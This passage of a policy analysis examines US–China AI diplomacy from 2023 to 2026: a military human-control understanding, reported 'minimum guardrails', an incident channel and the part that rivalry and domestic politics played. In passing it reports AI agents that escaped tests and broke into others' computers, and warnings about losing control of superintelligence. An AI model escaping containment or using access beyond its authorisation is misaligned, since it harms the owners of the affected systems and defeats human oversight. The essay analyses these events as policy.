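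Neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), contains only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control and does not list it among the points the two sides agreed on. The Lima statement of 2024 was narrower, covering only nuclear weapons, but firmer because both governments wrote it down.

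On the day of the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. The phrase is not in the Chinese account, and Bessent did not use it when describing the meeting's results. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails was good, according to The Korea Times, and Fox News reported him as saying that both leaders want regulations. "Minimum guardrails" is probably a loose paraphrase of remarks like these. Neither government has published a text, so it is too early to count the guardrails as an agreement.

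The leaders were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as the issues left for that meeting. Trade has a deadline, which AI lacks, because the truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### What the agreements have cost

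Six of the ten results in the table involve both the United States and China. Four are talks or alerts, and two are promises about military use. None includes shared testing or a verified limit on development, and so far none has required either country to stop building anything or give up any capability.

The two powers, however, made promises about how to use AI in war before they shared any method of testing it, although limits on use are supposed to be the more demanding kind of agreement. How demanding a limit is depends on what it forbids and whether anyone checks compliance. A state gives up less by making an unchecked promise not to do something it has little interest in doing than by showing a rival how to find a model's weaknesses.

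The military understanding could conflict with the aims of China's army if the two sides defined it strictly. The army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA. Requiring a person to approve each step would slow those decisions. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, in which case a human would be "involved" in name only.

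American allies managed to share testing practice with one another, while rival states dealing with the same technology in the same years did not. This is probably the best evidence in the record that rivalry lowers the level of agreement.

But the allies did not limit development either. The closest they have come to hard law is the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, a binding treaty that mainly covers human rights and democracy and exempts national security. Something other than rivalry with each other must therefore be preventing strict limits. It could still be their rivalry with China, since America and Britain would both see a cap that bound them but not China as giving China an advantage.

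### Agreements and the state of the rivalry

Competition over chips was intense at nearly every date in the table. The United States tightened its chip controls shortly before Bletchley, shortly after Lima and three days before Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, so Bessent's department was drafting restrictions on Chinese computing while he prepared the safety talks.

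General relations between the United States and China varied much more. They were bad for most of 2023 to 2025 and warm in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times and embraced at the airport in Shenzhen. The two governments made no joint announcements on AI between the Lima statement and September 2026, then produced two results in two months. Warmer relations seem to have made agreements more frequent, but the agreements have not yet become more demanding.

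VOA reported that McGuire told a panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because America leads but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. In the formal models, a close race gives both states more to gain from stopping, whereas McGuire describes a follower that keeps racing because it thinks it can still win. His view carries some weight because he worked on these policies, though he is also a firm critic of Beijing.

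### Whether the incidents outweighed rivalry

The timing makes it plausible that the summer's incidents led to the September channel. In May, before the incidents, the two presidents talked about guardrails, but the American text omitted AI. About ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, both governments put an incident channel in writing. By comparison, the 1963 hotline came eight months after the Cuban crisis. The channel also suits the incidents, since a government would want to know if another country's AI agent escaped a test and broke into someone else's computers.

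Other explanations for the timing are possible. White House officials wanted to "open up a conversation" on AI before the May summit, when both governments were already worried about Mythos, and officials needed something to announce at a state visit in September. The Mythos scare also gave Washington reasons both to cooperate and to compete. A model that can find weaknesses everywhere endangers both countries, but Amodei's estimate of a six-to-twelve-month lead was an argument for using that time to stay ahead.

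The incidents did not change the American position on limits. Trump ruled out limits on the day of the summit, after months of news about escaped agents. So the incidents may have shaped what the September agreement covered, while rivalry, or something that went along with it, may have kept the agreement small. An accident that killed people might do more. Liao expects mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", which is consistent with how little the near-accidents of the Cold War changed.

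The AI channel's slow start does not prove bad faith, because new bodies often take six months to begin work. Both governments badly wanted the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi chartered in May to manage tariffs, yet Ng reports that it did not hold its first meeting, by video, until 13 November. If the AI channel has no staff by spring 2027, the delay will be harder to excuse.

### Other explanations for the same record

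Domestic politics changed American policy more abruptly than anything China did. The United States hosted the new network of safety institutes in November 2024, then refused to sign a mild statement in Paris in February 2025. The rivalry with China was much the same in both months, but a new president, Donald Trump, had taken office. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the change in president, because on the day of Trump's inauguration the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and made the race look tighter.

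Politics may also explain why summits produce easy agreements. Analysts told The Korea Times that Trump went to Shenzhen hoping to improve his standing after his party lost Congress. George Chen, a consultant who was there for the business summit, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy to show results and build trust. On that view, an alert channel is an easy place to start on AI, as soybeans are on trade.

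Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their products in China and want America to keep its lead, but both also call for cooperation with Beijing on safety. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development. The American government has so far accepted the companies' arguments for keeping a lead and for talking to China, but not the slowdown that some of them want.

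A president who sees little danger in AI could reject limits and still accept a hotline, which requires little of him, so disbelief in the danger would produce almost the same record as rivalry. Xi speaks of human control at every meeting, which suggests that he is either more concerned or more polite. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that worry is growing in China about whether either government can contain the technology. Neither leader has yet given up anything for his stated view, so their words are weak evidence of how frightened they are.

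The dispute over the UN explains some failures to agree among many countries, but none between the United States and China. Washington can reject a world body and still make a deal with Beijing, as it did in September. Even if Washington changed its mind about the UN, David Sacks's objection that nobody could verify Chinese compliance would remain.

### Limits that nobody has proposed

No government has publicly offered its rival a verified limit on AI development since 2023, so there is no public proposal that rivalry can be shown to have defeated. By contrast, the dispute over inspections clearly helped defeat a full nuclear test ban. Officials may have expected a refusal and never asked, or they may not have wanted a limit. Minutes of the talks in Geneva, New York and Shenzhen might show which is true, but both governments keep them secret.

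There are also too few agreements to separate the effects of causes that changed at the same time. Between May and September 2026, relations warmed, AI agents escaped, executives asked for a slowdown, and an American election drew nearer. Any of these could have led to the channel.

States have agreed on almost nothing specific to AI for science. Bletchley's signatories named biotechnology as a danger, but the Chinese and American accounts of September 2026 mention neither biological design tools nor the national science programmes. The Genesis Mission was ten months old when China and the United States agreed on their incident channel, so competition in AI for science did not prevent the lowest level of agreement. A proposal to exchange tests of biological models would conflict more with that competition, because it would involve the laboratories that both governments are funding to win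 it.
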